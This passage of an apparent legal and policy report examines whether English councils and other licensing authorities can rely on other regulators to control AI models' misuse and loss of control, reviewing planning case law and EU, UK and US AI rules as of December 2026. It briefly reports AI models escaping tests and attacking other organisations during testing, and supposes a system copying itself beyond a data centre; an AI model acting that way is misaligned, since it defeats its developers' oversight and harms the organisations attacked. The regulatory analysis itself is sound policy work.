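The council granted permission, and the Court of Appeal quashed it because nobody had properly assessed the effects of spreading the manure. Estates Gazette's law report, *R (on the application of Squire) v Shropshire Council*, records that the committee had understood the permit correctly. The planning officer's mistake was to treat the future plan as covering more than it did. Local Government Lawyer (2019) describes the underlying error as a misplaced assumption that other regulatory processes would control the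 effects. The mistake was easy to make because the papers mentioned both a permit and a plan with the right titles.

#### Manure after treatment

Shropshire Council tried to avoid the same mistake with the chicken farm in *Caffyn*. The applicant first proposed to spread all the manure on its own fields. At the lowest legal limit for nitrogen, that would have required about 388 hectares, but it had only 79 available. Officers also worried that the haulage company in the back-up plan might spread the manure untreated on somebody else's land.

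The applicant then agreed to send all the manure to an anaerobic digester or a similar licensed plant. A digester breaks waste down without oxygen and produces gas that can be burned for energy. The Environment Agency regulates a digester's emissions. The council made this treatment a condition of the permission, and its officers considered the manure problem solved.

A digester also produces digestate, a residue that farmers spread on fields. It retains most of the manure's nitrogen and phosphorus, and too much of either can pollute rivers. Objectors had told the council this, but the officers' final report listed their points without answering them.

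Fordham ruled for the council on the untreated manure because it had considered the danger and imposed a condition suited to preventing it. He ruled against the council on the digestate because officers had recorded no judgement on whether its effects were too uncertain to assess, though they might have had good reasons for thinking so. The council's barrister argued that the digester was a form of mitigation. Fordham thought this was close to saying that processing the manure had ended the council's responsibility for its effects, an argument the Supreme Court had rejected for oil refining. He decided to quash the permission and send the application back to the council.

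A product regulator can inspect how a firm has adapted a model for a product such as the clinic assistant described earlier, what the assistant is allowed to do, and whether its filters work. But the adaptation may leave the underlying model able to write malicious software, just as the digester leaves phosphorus in the manure. An authority that relies on the product regulator should find out what that regulator's approval does not cover.

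The comparison also helps the authority. Fordham insisted that someone address the question, but he did not require a prediction for every field. He accepted that an assessment might have to be quite general, and left the council to decide whether a meaningful one was possible. A licensing authority that faces a risk from a model could meet a similar standard with a short, reasoned account of what it knows, what it does not know, and why it has drawn the line where it has.

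#### Traffic fumes with no permit

Gladman Developments wanted to build up to 330 homes at Newington in Kent. The extra traffic would pass through places where the air was already poor, and a planning inspector dismissed the company's appeal partly for that reason. The United Kingdom had a legal duty to bring air pollution below certain limits, and a court had recently ordered the government to produce a better plan. Gladman argued that the inspector should have assumed the government would comply, in which case the air would soon be clean enough.

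The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2019. The policy assumption applies where there is a parallel consenting regime, in which another body will make its own decision about the project's emissions. In Gateshead that body was the pollution inspectorate, and at Hinkley Point it was the nuclear regulator. No other body would decide whether to permit the exhaust fumes from the housing estate's residents. The inspector therefore did not have to assume that the government's general efforts would clean up the air on that road by the time people moved in.

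Gladman had also offered money for measures to reduce the pollution. The inspector had no evidence of how much difference they would make, so he was not satisfied that they would work, and the court upheld that conclusion too.

A council that approves an AI data centre because the government has a strategy for AI safety would be in a weaker position than Gladman. The government at least had a legal duty on air quality, with numerical limits that a court could enforce. A strategy does not oblige any official to decide whether a particular developer may train or release a particular model.

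### Leaving carbon to national government

The Bristol Airport decision is the best argument on the other side. The airport's owners wanted to raise its passenger limit from 10 million to 12 million a year, and the local council refused. Three planning inspectors allowed the expansion in 2022. They accepted that the extra flights would add to carbon emissions, but treated those emissions as mainly a matter for national government. The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the Secretary of State to keep the country within its carbon budgets, legal limits on total emissions over five-year periods. Airlines must also account for carbon under emissions trading and offsetting schemes.

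Campaigners challenged the decision and lost in the High Court in January 2023. Mr Justice Lane held that the inspectors could assume the Secretary of State would comply with the statutory duty, and could take the other national controls into account. The inspectors did not have to use a local planning decision to make national aviation policy.

The inspectors in the Bristol case could leave carbon from the extra flights to national controls, even though no official would issue each flight with a carbon permit of the kind the incinerator needed. This seems to conflict with *Gladman*, but the courts upheld the planning inspectors' judgement in both cases. The two decisions are compatible if a national duty can justify relying on national controls without always requiring it.

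The type of harm also matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from Bristol or Birmingham, so the government can in principle allow more flying and require emissions cuts elsewhere. It can't offset local air pollution this way, because cleaner air in Leeds doesn't help people in Newington.

The argument for applying *Bristol Airport* to AI is serious. The harm from a dangerous model does not depend on where the servers are, and a local refusal may just move the project. A county council is also an odd body to decide how capable the country's AI should be. Lord Sales had a similar worry about climate policy in his *Finch* dissent. These points support national control of AI models, and a council could reasonably give them weight.

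They do not show that national control exists. In *Bristol Airport*, the law limited total emissions, a named minister had a statutory duty to keep within that limit, and airlines had to account for their emissions through a trading scheme. Britain has no comparable limit on the danger from AI models, no minister with a duty to keep within one and no trading scheme. It is also hard to see how such a scheme could work, because one developer's extra safety testing does not cancel out an attack carried out with another developer's model.

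A council may therefore give little weight to a risk from the models because it thinks a national body should deal with it. That is a judgement about the council's own role, and a court might uphold it. If the council says that national government *is* dealing with the risk, it is making a factual claim and would need evidence. *Bristol Airport* is a better precedent for the judgement about the council's role than for the factual claim.

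### Taking advice and giving the decision away

An authority that relies on another regulator still makes its own decision. In *Lavender* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The Minister of Housing and Local Government had a policy of not releasing such land for mineral working unless the Minister of Agriculture agreed. The Minister of Agriculture did not agree, so the Housing Minister dismissed the company's appeal.

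Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision because Parliament had given the appeal to the housing minister, who had in effect let a colleague decide it. The minister could have had a policy on farmland and given the agricultural objection great weight, but he had to consider the case himself. In *Gateshead*, by contrast, the Secretary of State looked at the incinerator and concluded that the controls were adequate for that plant.

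A council would repeat the mistake in *Lavender* if it resolved to approve every AI data centre unless an expert institute objected, because it would be letting the institute decide without a statute giving it that role. The council could properly ask the institute for advice, read it and then explain its view of that advice.

*Cornwall Waste Forum* (2012) concerned a plant that would burn waste to generate energy. The Court of Appeal held that the Secretary of State could follow the agreed position of the Environment Agency and Natural England on the plant's emissions. His decision could be challenged on that ground only if their guidance was materially flawed. Fordham summarises later case law on protected habitats that goes further. The courts expect an authority to give significant weight to the expert agency's views, and it needs cogent reasons to depart from them.

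An expert body may be right that a model is dangerous and still have no power to stop its release. A licensing authority can use the body's report to judge how serious the risk is, but it cannot assume that the body will prevent the harm.

A licensing authority should also take care when interpreting a reply of "no comment". At Balcombe, the Health and Safety Executive gave "No comment" as its formal response to the planning application, and the council took this to mean that it had no objection. But the Executive had also told the planning officer that a planning application would not contain enough information to assess the well, and that it would do so later. If an AI body replied "no comment", the council should ask whether it had no concerns, had not looked, or considered the matter outside its remit.

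In the United States, a federal appeal court in Washington took a stricter view of reliance in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Campaigners had challenged the Commission's rules for assessing the environmental effects of nuclear power stations. Under these rules, if another agency had certified that a station met that agency's standards, for example on water pollution, the Commission would not examine that subject independently. The court held this unlawful under the National Environmental Policy Act.

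The court reasoned that the certifying agency and the Commission had different tasks. The agency checked whether the station met a minimum standard for one kind of harm. The Commission had to weigh all the environmental costs against the benefits, and a station could meet every separate standard and still do too much damage overall. The Commission could also require more than the minimum. No certifying agency had the task of weighing the total costs against the benefits, so nobody would do it if the Commission declined.

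Congress narrowed *Calvert Cliffs* in 1972. Preferring a clear division of labour on water pollution, it barred federal licensing agencies from using the National Environmental Policy Act to reopen limits set under the Clean Water Act or to impose their own. American courts have also since become more deferential to agencies, as *Seven County* showed. But *Calvert Cliffs* is still useful for understanding what a certificate can prove. If a testing body certifies that a model passed its cyber tests, that is evidence about one danger, but it does not settle whether a hospital regulator should allow the model to control equipment.

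### What to find out before relying

The cases can be reduced to four questions: does a regime exist, does it cover this risk, will it act in time, and is there evidence that it will not work? If the answers to all four are good, the authority can usually leave control of the risk to somebody else and explain why, but it has no support in the cases for skipping a question because the answer is inconvenient.

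An official answering the first question should be able to name the body and the law that gives it power over the activity, such as the power to refuse a permit, set conditions or order someone to stop. A developer's voluntary promise may reduce the danger, but it is not a regulatory regime. It also helps to ask whether the body has duties as well as powers, since a regulator that may act but never has to might not have looked at the project at all.

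The easiest way to check whether another regulator's powers reach a harm is to start with the harm and work backwards. Suppose an attacker uses a model trained at the data centre to disable a hospital's computers. An environmental permit for the data centre's backup generators addresses a real hazard, but not that attack. Data-protection law might cover any patient records the attacker steals, but not the model's ability to break in. The official should write down the part of the harm that no power reaches, because a general statement that "other legislation applies" would hide it.

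How early the other regulator must be able to act depends on when the danger begins. At Balcombe, the operator had to notify the Health and Safety Executive of its plans before work on the well started. For an AI model, the danger may begin before release. One of the two models that escaped in the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 had not been released. A regulator whose powers began only when a developer put a model on the market could not have acted on that model before it escaped. The authority should also ask whether the regulator can reconsider its decision when the developer updates the model.

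The law is least settled on the last question. In *Balcombe*, Wolfe argued that a council should not assume that controls will work if it has evidence that they may not. Gilbart found no such evidence in the case, and added that an authority has discretion to leave regulatory matters to the regulators. So he did not have to decide how much evidence would make reliance irrational. In *Caffyn*, the claimant cited another recent judgment, which had recorded undisputed evidence that farm pollution rules were failing to prevent harm. She still lost the point on untreated manure, where the council had added a condition of its own.

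A council can at least make enquiries. Objectors at Balcombe said that the Health and Safety Executive was not doing its job. They were worried about an old well, only ten metres from the new one, which had been sealed in 1987 and which nobody had inspected since. The planning officer emailed the Executive about their concerns. It replied that the law did not require it to inspect abandoned wells, that the operator had surveyed both wells to avoid a collision, and that wells are often that close together. The officer summarised this reply in her report, so residents could see what the council was relying on, even if they thought the answer inadequate.

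With AI, a licensing authority may have as much reason to doubt the science of testing as to doubt the regulator. The *International AI Safety Report* found that tests before release are an unreliable guide, so a new regulator could have wide powers and conscientious staff and still be unable to tell whether a model is safe. Relying on that regulator would not automatically be unlawful, since the courts accepted some uncertainty in *Gateshead* and over Hinkley Point. But the authority would need to ask the regulator how it deals with the weakness in its tests, and include the answer in the reasons for its decision.

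## Finding out which body, if any, covers misuse and loss of control

An official who wants to rely on another regulator for an AI model's dangers has to be able to name that regulator. Many public bodies now work on AI safety, and their press releases can make them hard to tell apart. Some can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, while others can only ask to examine it.

A coverage check sorts them out. The official lists every body that might control the risk and asks the same questions about each:

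- Does it have legal power over the company that develops the model?
- Does it have a duty to use that power?
- Can it get access to the model if the developer objects?
- Does it have staff who can test the model?
- Can it act before anyone suffers harm?
- What penalty can it impose on a developer that disobeys?

Power and expertise need to be checked separately because bodies often have one without the other. A health inspectorate can close a clinic but could not test the model behind the clinic's software. A university laboratory could test the model but could do little about the results beyond publishing them. A coverage gap exists when no body has the power, the duty and the means to control a risk.

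The official should run the check separately for misuse and loss of control. Most misuse begins when outsiders get hold of a model, so a regulator whose powers start at release may still be able to act in time. But loss of control can happen before release, as the escape from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 showed, so the same regulator may be too late to prevent it.

### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to making a regulator responsible for model-level risk. It puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". This is, roughly, risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety or security across the Union. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.

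According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), these developers must test their models, including by deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse them. They must assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines they run on from cyberattack. These duties also apply to developers that publish their models under an open licence.

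The amended AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

#### The code of practice

The particular dangers are listed in a code of practice, not in the articles of the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Union published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but only on a large scale. Smaller crimes committed with a model, such as emptying one bank account, are a matter for the police.

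The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48. A developer that has not signed must still meet its duties under the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, each developer decides how much risk it will accept and explains its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises models. The Office can challenge that reasoning, but no public body has set a limit on dangerous capability comparable to the legal limits on air pollution.

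#### Who supervises the model and who supervises the product

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, but who supervises products built on them depends partly on who developed them. Under Article 75 of the Act, explained in recital 161, the AI Office supervised an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, extended this rule to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, as its recitals explain (Council of the EU and European Parliament, 2026). There are exceptions, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor.

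The AI Office also oversees AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems.

Suppose the clinic assistant is on sale in Europe. The firm that makes it rents its model from an unrelated developer, so a national authority supervises the assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. If the developer's sister company made the assistant instead, the AI Office would supervise the assistant as well, unless a sector exception left it with the national authority. Medical devices are an obvious candidate for an exception, so an official would need to read the amended Article 75 before naming the supervisor.

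Article 75, as the Union adopted it in 2024, allows a national authority to ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a model when the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product without it. This gives product regulators a way to get information from the developer, but only after an investigation has stalled.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also addressed one kind of misuse at the product level by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban can cover a general-purpose image tool whose maker never intended this use, if such images are foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate. Legislators could write a rule this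 specific because they could describe the harmful output, which would be much harder to do for loss of control.

#### What the Commission can do

The duties on developers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an official needs to know when the developer released the model.

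The Commission can first require documents from the developer. If the documents leave questions open, it can evaluate the model itself and demand the technical access to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman mentioned recall when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with particular incidents.

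Unlike a nuclear operator, however, an AI developer does not need its regulator's consent before going ahead, and may release a model unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission also chooses when to evaluate a model, so an official can't infer from its silence that anyone has tested it.

Its capacity is limited too. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises it. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus call for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but they do not fund any posts. Thirty-six people may be enough to question a handful of large developers, but they could hardly test every update to every leading model, even if the tests were reliable.

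So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the 24th. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and separately asked some developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Arab48's less precise account, which describes the Commission as reviewing the safety measures of more than 30 companies, suggests a broader safety inquiry than Mondaq reports.

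#### Before release

European coverage is weakest before a model goes on the market, because the Act exempts research, testing and development at that stage. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and signatories to the code agree to assess risks during development. It is not settled whether the Commission could penalise a developer because an unreleased model escaped from a test.

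The Commission may soon have to decide whether incidents during internal research are covered. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. Both companies had disclosed that models attacked other organisations during tests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemptions. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is studying the replies. Until it takes a position, an official should record coverage of escapes from a laboratory as uncertain.

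### The United Kingdom

Since a March 2023 white paper, British governments have left AI to existing regulators, each within its own sector. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes this approach as adaptable and grounded in context, but adds that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise they would need.

In its February 2024 response to the white-paper consultation, the government accepted that existing rules often apply to the organisations that deploy AI, and that these organisations may be badly placed to identify or reduce the risks of highly capable models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms, but that no single body co-ordinates them and the law does not target the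 companies that create the systems.

The Financial Conduct Authority mainly supervises how financial firms use a model. Financial regulators gain some direct powers over a model's developer if the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier to the financial system. But those powers exist to keep financial services running, and would not let the Authority decide whether a model is safe to release.

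#### The AI Security Institute

British officials are most likely to name the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 to test advanced models, as the body that covers misuse and loss of control. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, calls the Institute an internationally recognised centre for testing and research, but also states that it "is not a regulator".

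The Institute depends on the co-operation of the companies it tests. The MPs point out that this does not guarantee that the Institute will get access to a model before release or that companies will disclose incidents. It also does not guarantee that anyone will act if the Institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

The Institute's access to models has already failed in two ways. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let it test models before release, but Computer Weekly later described MPs' concern at reports that it had been unable to get some of them. More recently, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting access to leading models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October 2026 the Institute was testing leading models again,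 including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but British officials could not have prevented the interruption and could not prevent another.

The government once promised to give the Institute a statutory basis. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen the Institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. Even if Parliament had passed such a law, the Institute might still have had no power to compel anyone. An official should therefore check which specific powers a statute gives a body, not just whether it mentions the body.

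#### Bills and promises since September 2026

The same response also promised a consultation on binding rules for the most powerful models, but no such law exists. The MPs' November report found no UK legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced models. It listed missing powers, including those to access models, control internal use and training, require incident reports, and halt a release. MPs heard evidence that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

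The nearest thing to new law is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government will "explore" strengthening the bill and the wider regime, and will look at how organisations could report incidents and near misses. Press coverage of a ministerial speech in October went further, suggesting that the government would amend the bill to deal with loss of control.

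Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might fall on the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack rather than on the AI companies. The published text supports her criticism, as it commits the government to very little.

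As the government introduced it in 2025, this bill would bring large data centres under cyber-security rules. A regulator would oversee how well the operator protects the building's networks and keeps the service running. A planning officer could easily assume that this oversight also covers AI safety, but a developer could comply fully and still train a dangerous model there.

### The United States

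Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The federal government does have a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department's standards agency. The department renamed it in 2025 and told it to work with developers through voluntary agreements. Like the British institute, it has experts but cannot order a developer to delay a release.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, with commitments on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is not legally enforceable, so it does not count as control by a regulator.

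Some federal powers are firm but concern something other than misuse and loss of control. For example, the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American companies may sell to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department issued a rule on 16 November to deal with Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. Such rules affect who can train a large model, but they do not require anyone to examine what the model can do.

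#### State laws

State law goes further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish information about each new model when they release it. These risks include a model helping with biological or similar weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

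California's law is unusual because it also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

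These duties give officials information, but no Californian official can stop a model's release or require the developer to hand it over for testing. The reporting duty also has a gap, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an AI system broke into several companies' computers without hurting anyone, the incident might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition.

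As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet in effect. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Officials in other states with their own laws, such as Illinois, would need to ask the same questions about those laws.

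#### Attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to discourage state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws by implication. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. An official should therefore treat a state's law as valid until a court or Congress displaces it.

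Political pressure can still change the result. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version before any court had ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and the AI company xAI had brought against the original.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. California and New York have concentrated on these subjects.

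On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline of a different version, in which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text, and, according to Lau and colleagues, the other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not endorsed the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which may help the new version, but for now a licensing authority should give neither version any weight.

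### The result in December 2026

In the table below, "covered" means that a body can require a developer to act before the harm occurs and has some way to find out when it should. "Partly" means that the body has powers over only some of the harm, or cannot use them to stop it.

| Body | Power over the developer | Ability to test the model | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Office) | Can demand information and access, order a restriction or recall, and fine | Yes, with a small staff | Covered for large-scale harm from models on the EU market | Covered for models on the EU market; uncertain before release |
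| National authorities in the EU | Mainly over products, not models | Varies | Partly: misuse of a particular product | Partly: the behaviour of a particular product |
| UK sector regulators | Little or none; their powers are over firms and products in their sector | Generally weak | Partly: within the sector | Partly: within the sector |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Yes, when it gets access | Not covered | Not covered |
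| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Yes, by agreement | Not covered | Not covered |
| California (Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services) | Can enforce publication and reporting duties | No right to test | Partly: catastrophic risks, with no power to stop a release | Partly: includes internal use, with no power to stop it |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Not applicable yet | Not yet covered | Not yet covered |

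Only the European Commission has powers that could stop a developer from supplying a dangerous model. "Covered" here means that the Commission has the legal power to act. It has had these powers for four months, and nobody yet knows how quickly it would use them against a developer that resisted.

Britain has a gap in coverage for both misuse and loss of control. A regulator may control how a bank or clinic uses a model, but none has power over the developer's decision to train or release it. In the United States, coverage depends partly on where the developer does business, and the states' strongest powers concern disclosure.

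Whoever runs the check should record its date, because the answer can change within weeks. A planning authority that checked the European position in late July 2026 would have done so a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and a check of New York's law in December will be out of date in January.

### Mistakes that make coverage look better than it is

The most common mistake is to count guidance as regulation. A useful test is to ask what would happen if a developer ignored it. In his October speech, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The advice is sound, but no British regulator could make a developer follow it. Although the European code is also voluntary, a developer that ignored it would still face the duties and fines in the AI Act.

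Another mistake is to treat a power to punish as a power to prevent, although the prospect of a large fine does give a company a reason to be careful. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of building a leading model. A European fine of 3% of worldwide turnover is a much stronger deterrent.

Criminal law has a similar limit. The police can arrest a person who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, and fear of arrest deters some people, but it will not deter an attacker in a country that refuses to extradite him. If developers lose control of a model, there may be no attacker to deter.

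An order to withdraw a model can work if the developer runs the model on its own machines and can switch it off, but it comes too late once people have downloaded the weights. For an open-weight model, the official should ask what the regulator can do before the developer publishes the weights.

The last mistake is overlooking models developed abroad. In their November report, British MPs note that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the United Kingdom's jurisdiction. The MPs are particularly concerned about Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control after release. An English data centre could run one of these models for hundreds of customers even if the developer had no office or employees in the country. Powers over British companies would cover the data centre's operator and its customers, but not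 the people who trained the model.

Parliament could apply a law to foreign developers that supply the British market, as the European Union has done for its own market. Enforcing it would be harder, because while a large company with European sales has something to lose from a fine or a ban, an anonymous group that posts a model online may not.

A British official can't name the European Commission as the body that controls the risk of misuse or loss of control in the United Kingdom, because the Commission acts to protect people in the Union and has no duty to consider users in Britain. If the Commission makes a developer fix a model, the developer may well supply the improved version everywhere, but it could also keep selling the old one in Britain. The official can still mention the Commission's work as evidence that the risk may be lower.

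## What the authority can do when no regulator covers the risk

As of December 2026, Britain has no regulator with power over the training or release of AI models. An English council would still have to decide any data-centre application it received. It could assess the risk itself, attach conditions, make a binding agreement, grant permission in stages, refer the case to ministers, refuse permission, or grant it and record that no regulator covers the risk. It would probably combine several of these.

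None of the seven choices gives a council much control over a model, because a council's planning powers cover the use of land. A product regulator can do more with some of these choices, because the model's behaviour is part of what it licenses.

### Assessing the risk with outside advice

A council needs no special power to ask a university, a consultant or the AI Security Institute for advice. If the project needs an environmental assessment, the council can also require the applicant to give more information about its likely significant effects. It can't make anyone hand over a model for testing.

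On misuse, an adviser could find out whether the tenant tests if its models can help with cyberattacks, who will be able to use the models, and whether the tenant plans to publish the weights. On loss of control, the adviser could ask who has authority to shut the machines down and how quickly staff could cut them off from the internet. Advice reduces neither risk until somebody acts on it, and a planning authority is better placed to act on the answers about loss of control, because some of them concern the building.

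An authority also does harm if it hides the inconvenient parts of the advice it receives. Solicitors Journal's *Guardians of Whitewebbs Park v Enfield* describes a 2026 case in which Tottenham Hotspur wanted to build a football academy on green-belt land in north London. The club claimed the scheme would increase biodiversity by 33%, but the council's own ecology officer thought 19% more plausible. The council then commissioned a second review, paid for by the club, which supported the club's figure. Officers told the planning committee that the ecology officer had no objection, and did not mention that he disputed the figure. The High Court quashed the planning permission.

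A council that takes advice on AI could easily end up in a similar position. Few people can evaluate a leading model, and many of them work or have worked for AI developers. The council should publish each adviser's full report, say who paid for it, and tell the committee where the advisers disagree.

### Attaching conditions

The Town and Country Planning Act 1990 lets a council attach the conditions it thinks fit to a planning permission. The textbook chapter *Planning Conditions and Obligations and the Community Infrastructure Levy* explains that a condition binds later owners of the land as well as the applicant, unless it is worded otherwise. This is useful for a building that may change hands several times.

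The courts limit this power. In *Newbury* (1980), the House of Lords held that a condition is lawful only if it serves a planning purpose, relates fairly and reasonably to the development, and is not so unreasonable that no sensible authority would impose it.

National policy asks for more. According to the government's guidance, *Use of planning conditions*, every condition must be:

- necessary;
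- relevant to planning;
- relevant to the development;
- enforceable;
- precise;
- reasonable in all other respects.

The guidance cites paragraph 55 of the National Planning Policy Framework for these tests, but by January 2026 they had moved to paragraph 57 (Board and Smith, 2026, *Planning Conditions Webinar Slides*). The government published a new Framework on 17 August 2026, so a council should take the current wording from there. The new Framework also includes a policy on other regulatory regimes. Planning Portal's *Government publishes latest NPPF with new strategic sites policy* (2026) says the government kept that policy word for word from its consultation draft. A council should therefore not quote paragraph 201 of the old version.

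#### Three draft conditions

Suppose a council considers these conditions for a data centre whose tenant will train AI models:

- **Safety contact.** Before any server enters service, the operator must give the council and the fire service the name and 24-hour telephone number of a person with authority to disconnect the servers from power and outside networks.
- **Notice of training.** The operator must give the council 30 days' notice before anyone uses the site to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
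- **Model audit.** Nobody may release a model trained at the site until an independent auditor has confirmed that it is safe.

| Test | Safety contact | Notice of training | Model audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, if the fire service needs the contact | No; the council could not act on the notice | No, unless the council could refuse permission over the model |
| Relevant to planning | Yes; it concerns emergencies at the site | Doubtful | No |
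| Relevant to the development | Yes | Yes | Doubtful; the release may happen anywhere |
| Enforceable | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | No; there is no agreed standard for "safe" |
| Reasonable | Yes | Probably | No |
| **Result** | **Passes** | **Fails** | **Fails** |

The safety contact condition passes the tests because the council can justify it without mentioning AI. A large data centre has batteries, backup fuel and high-voltage equipment, and firefighters need to reach someone who can turn equipment off. Necessity is the test most likely to cause trouble. The Local Government Association's *Effective use of conditions* suggests asking whether the development would be unacceptable without the condition, so the council would want evidence from the fire service. The condition would do almost nothing about misuse. It would help a little with loss of control, because the contact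 could isolate the servers if an AI system escaped, but the system might already have copied itself elsewhere.

Notice of a training run would give the council useful information, and the threshold makes the draft precise. But the council has no power to stop the run or require tests, so the notice would not make the development any more acceptable. An enforcement officer would also struggle to check compliance, because servers training a model look much the same from outside as servers answering customers' questions. The council could lawfully limit generator noise during heavy use, but that would not control the training itself.

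The audit condition would control both risks best if auditors could reliably tell whether a model is safe. But it fails because it regulates what the tenant does with its software after the software leaves the building. It would also give the auditor a veto that no statute provides for. No other British regime requires such an audit, so the condition would not breach the rule, in an older copy of the government guidance published by Camden Council, that conditions requiring compliance with other regulatory regimes fail the necessity test. Even so, the release of a model is not a planning matter.

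A medical-device regulator could reasonably demand an audit like this for the clinic assistant if its statute allowed this and the audit concerned how the model behaved in the clinic.

### Making a binding agreement

Section 106 of the 1990 Act lets anyone with an interest in land bind themselves to restrict what happens on it, carry out certain activities there or pay money to the council. These obligations also bind later owners, and the council can enforce them by injunction.

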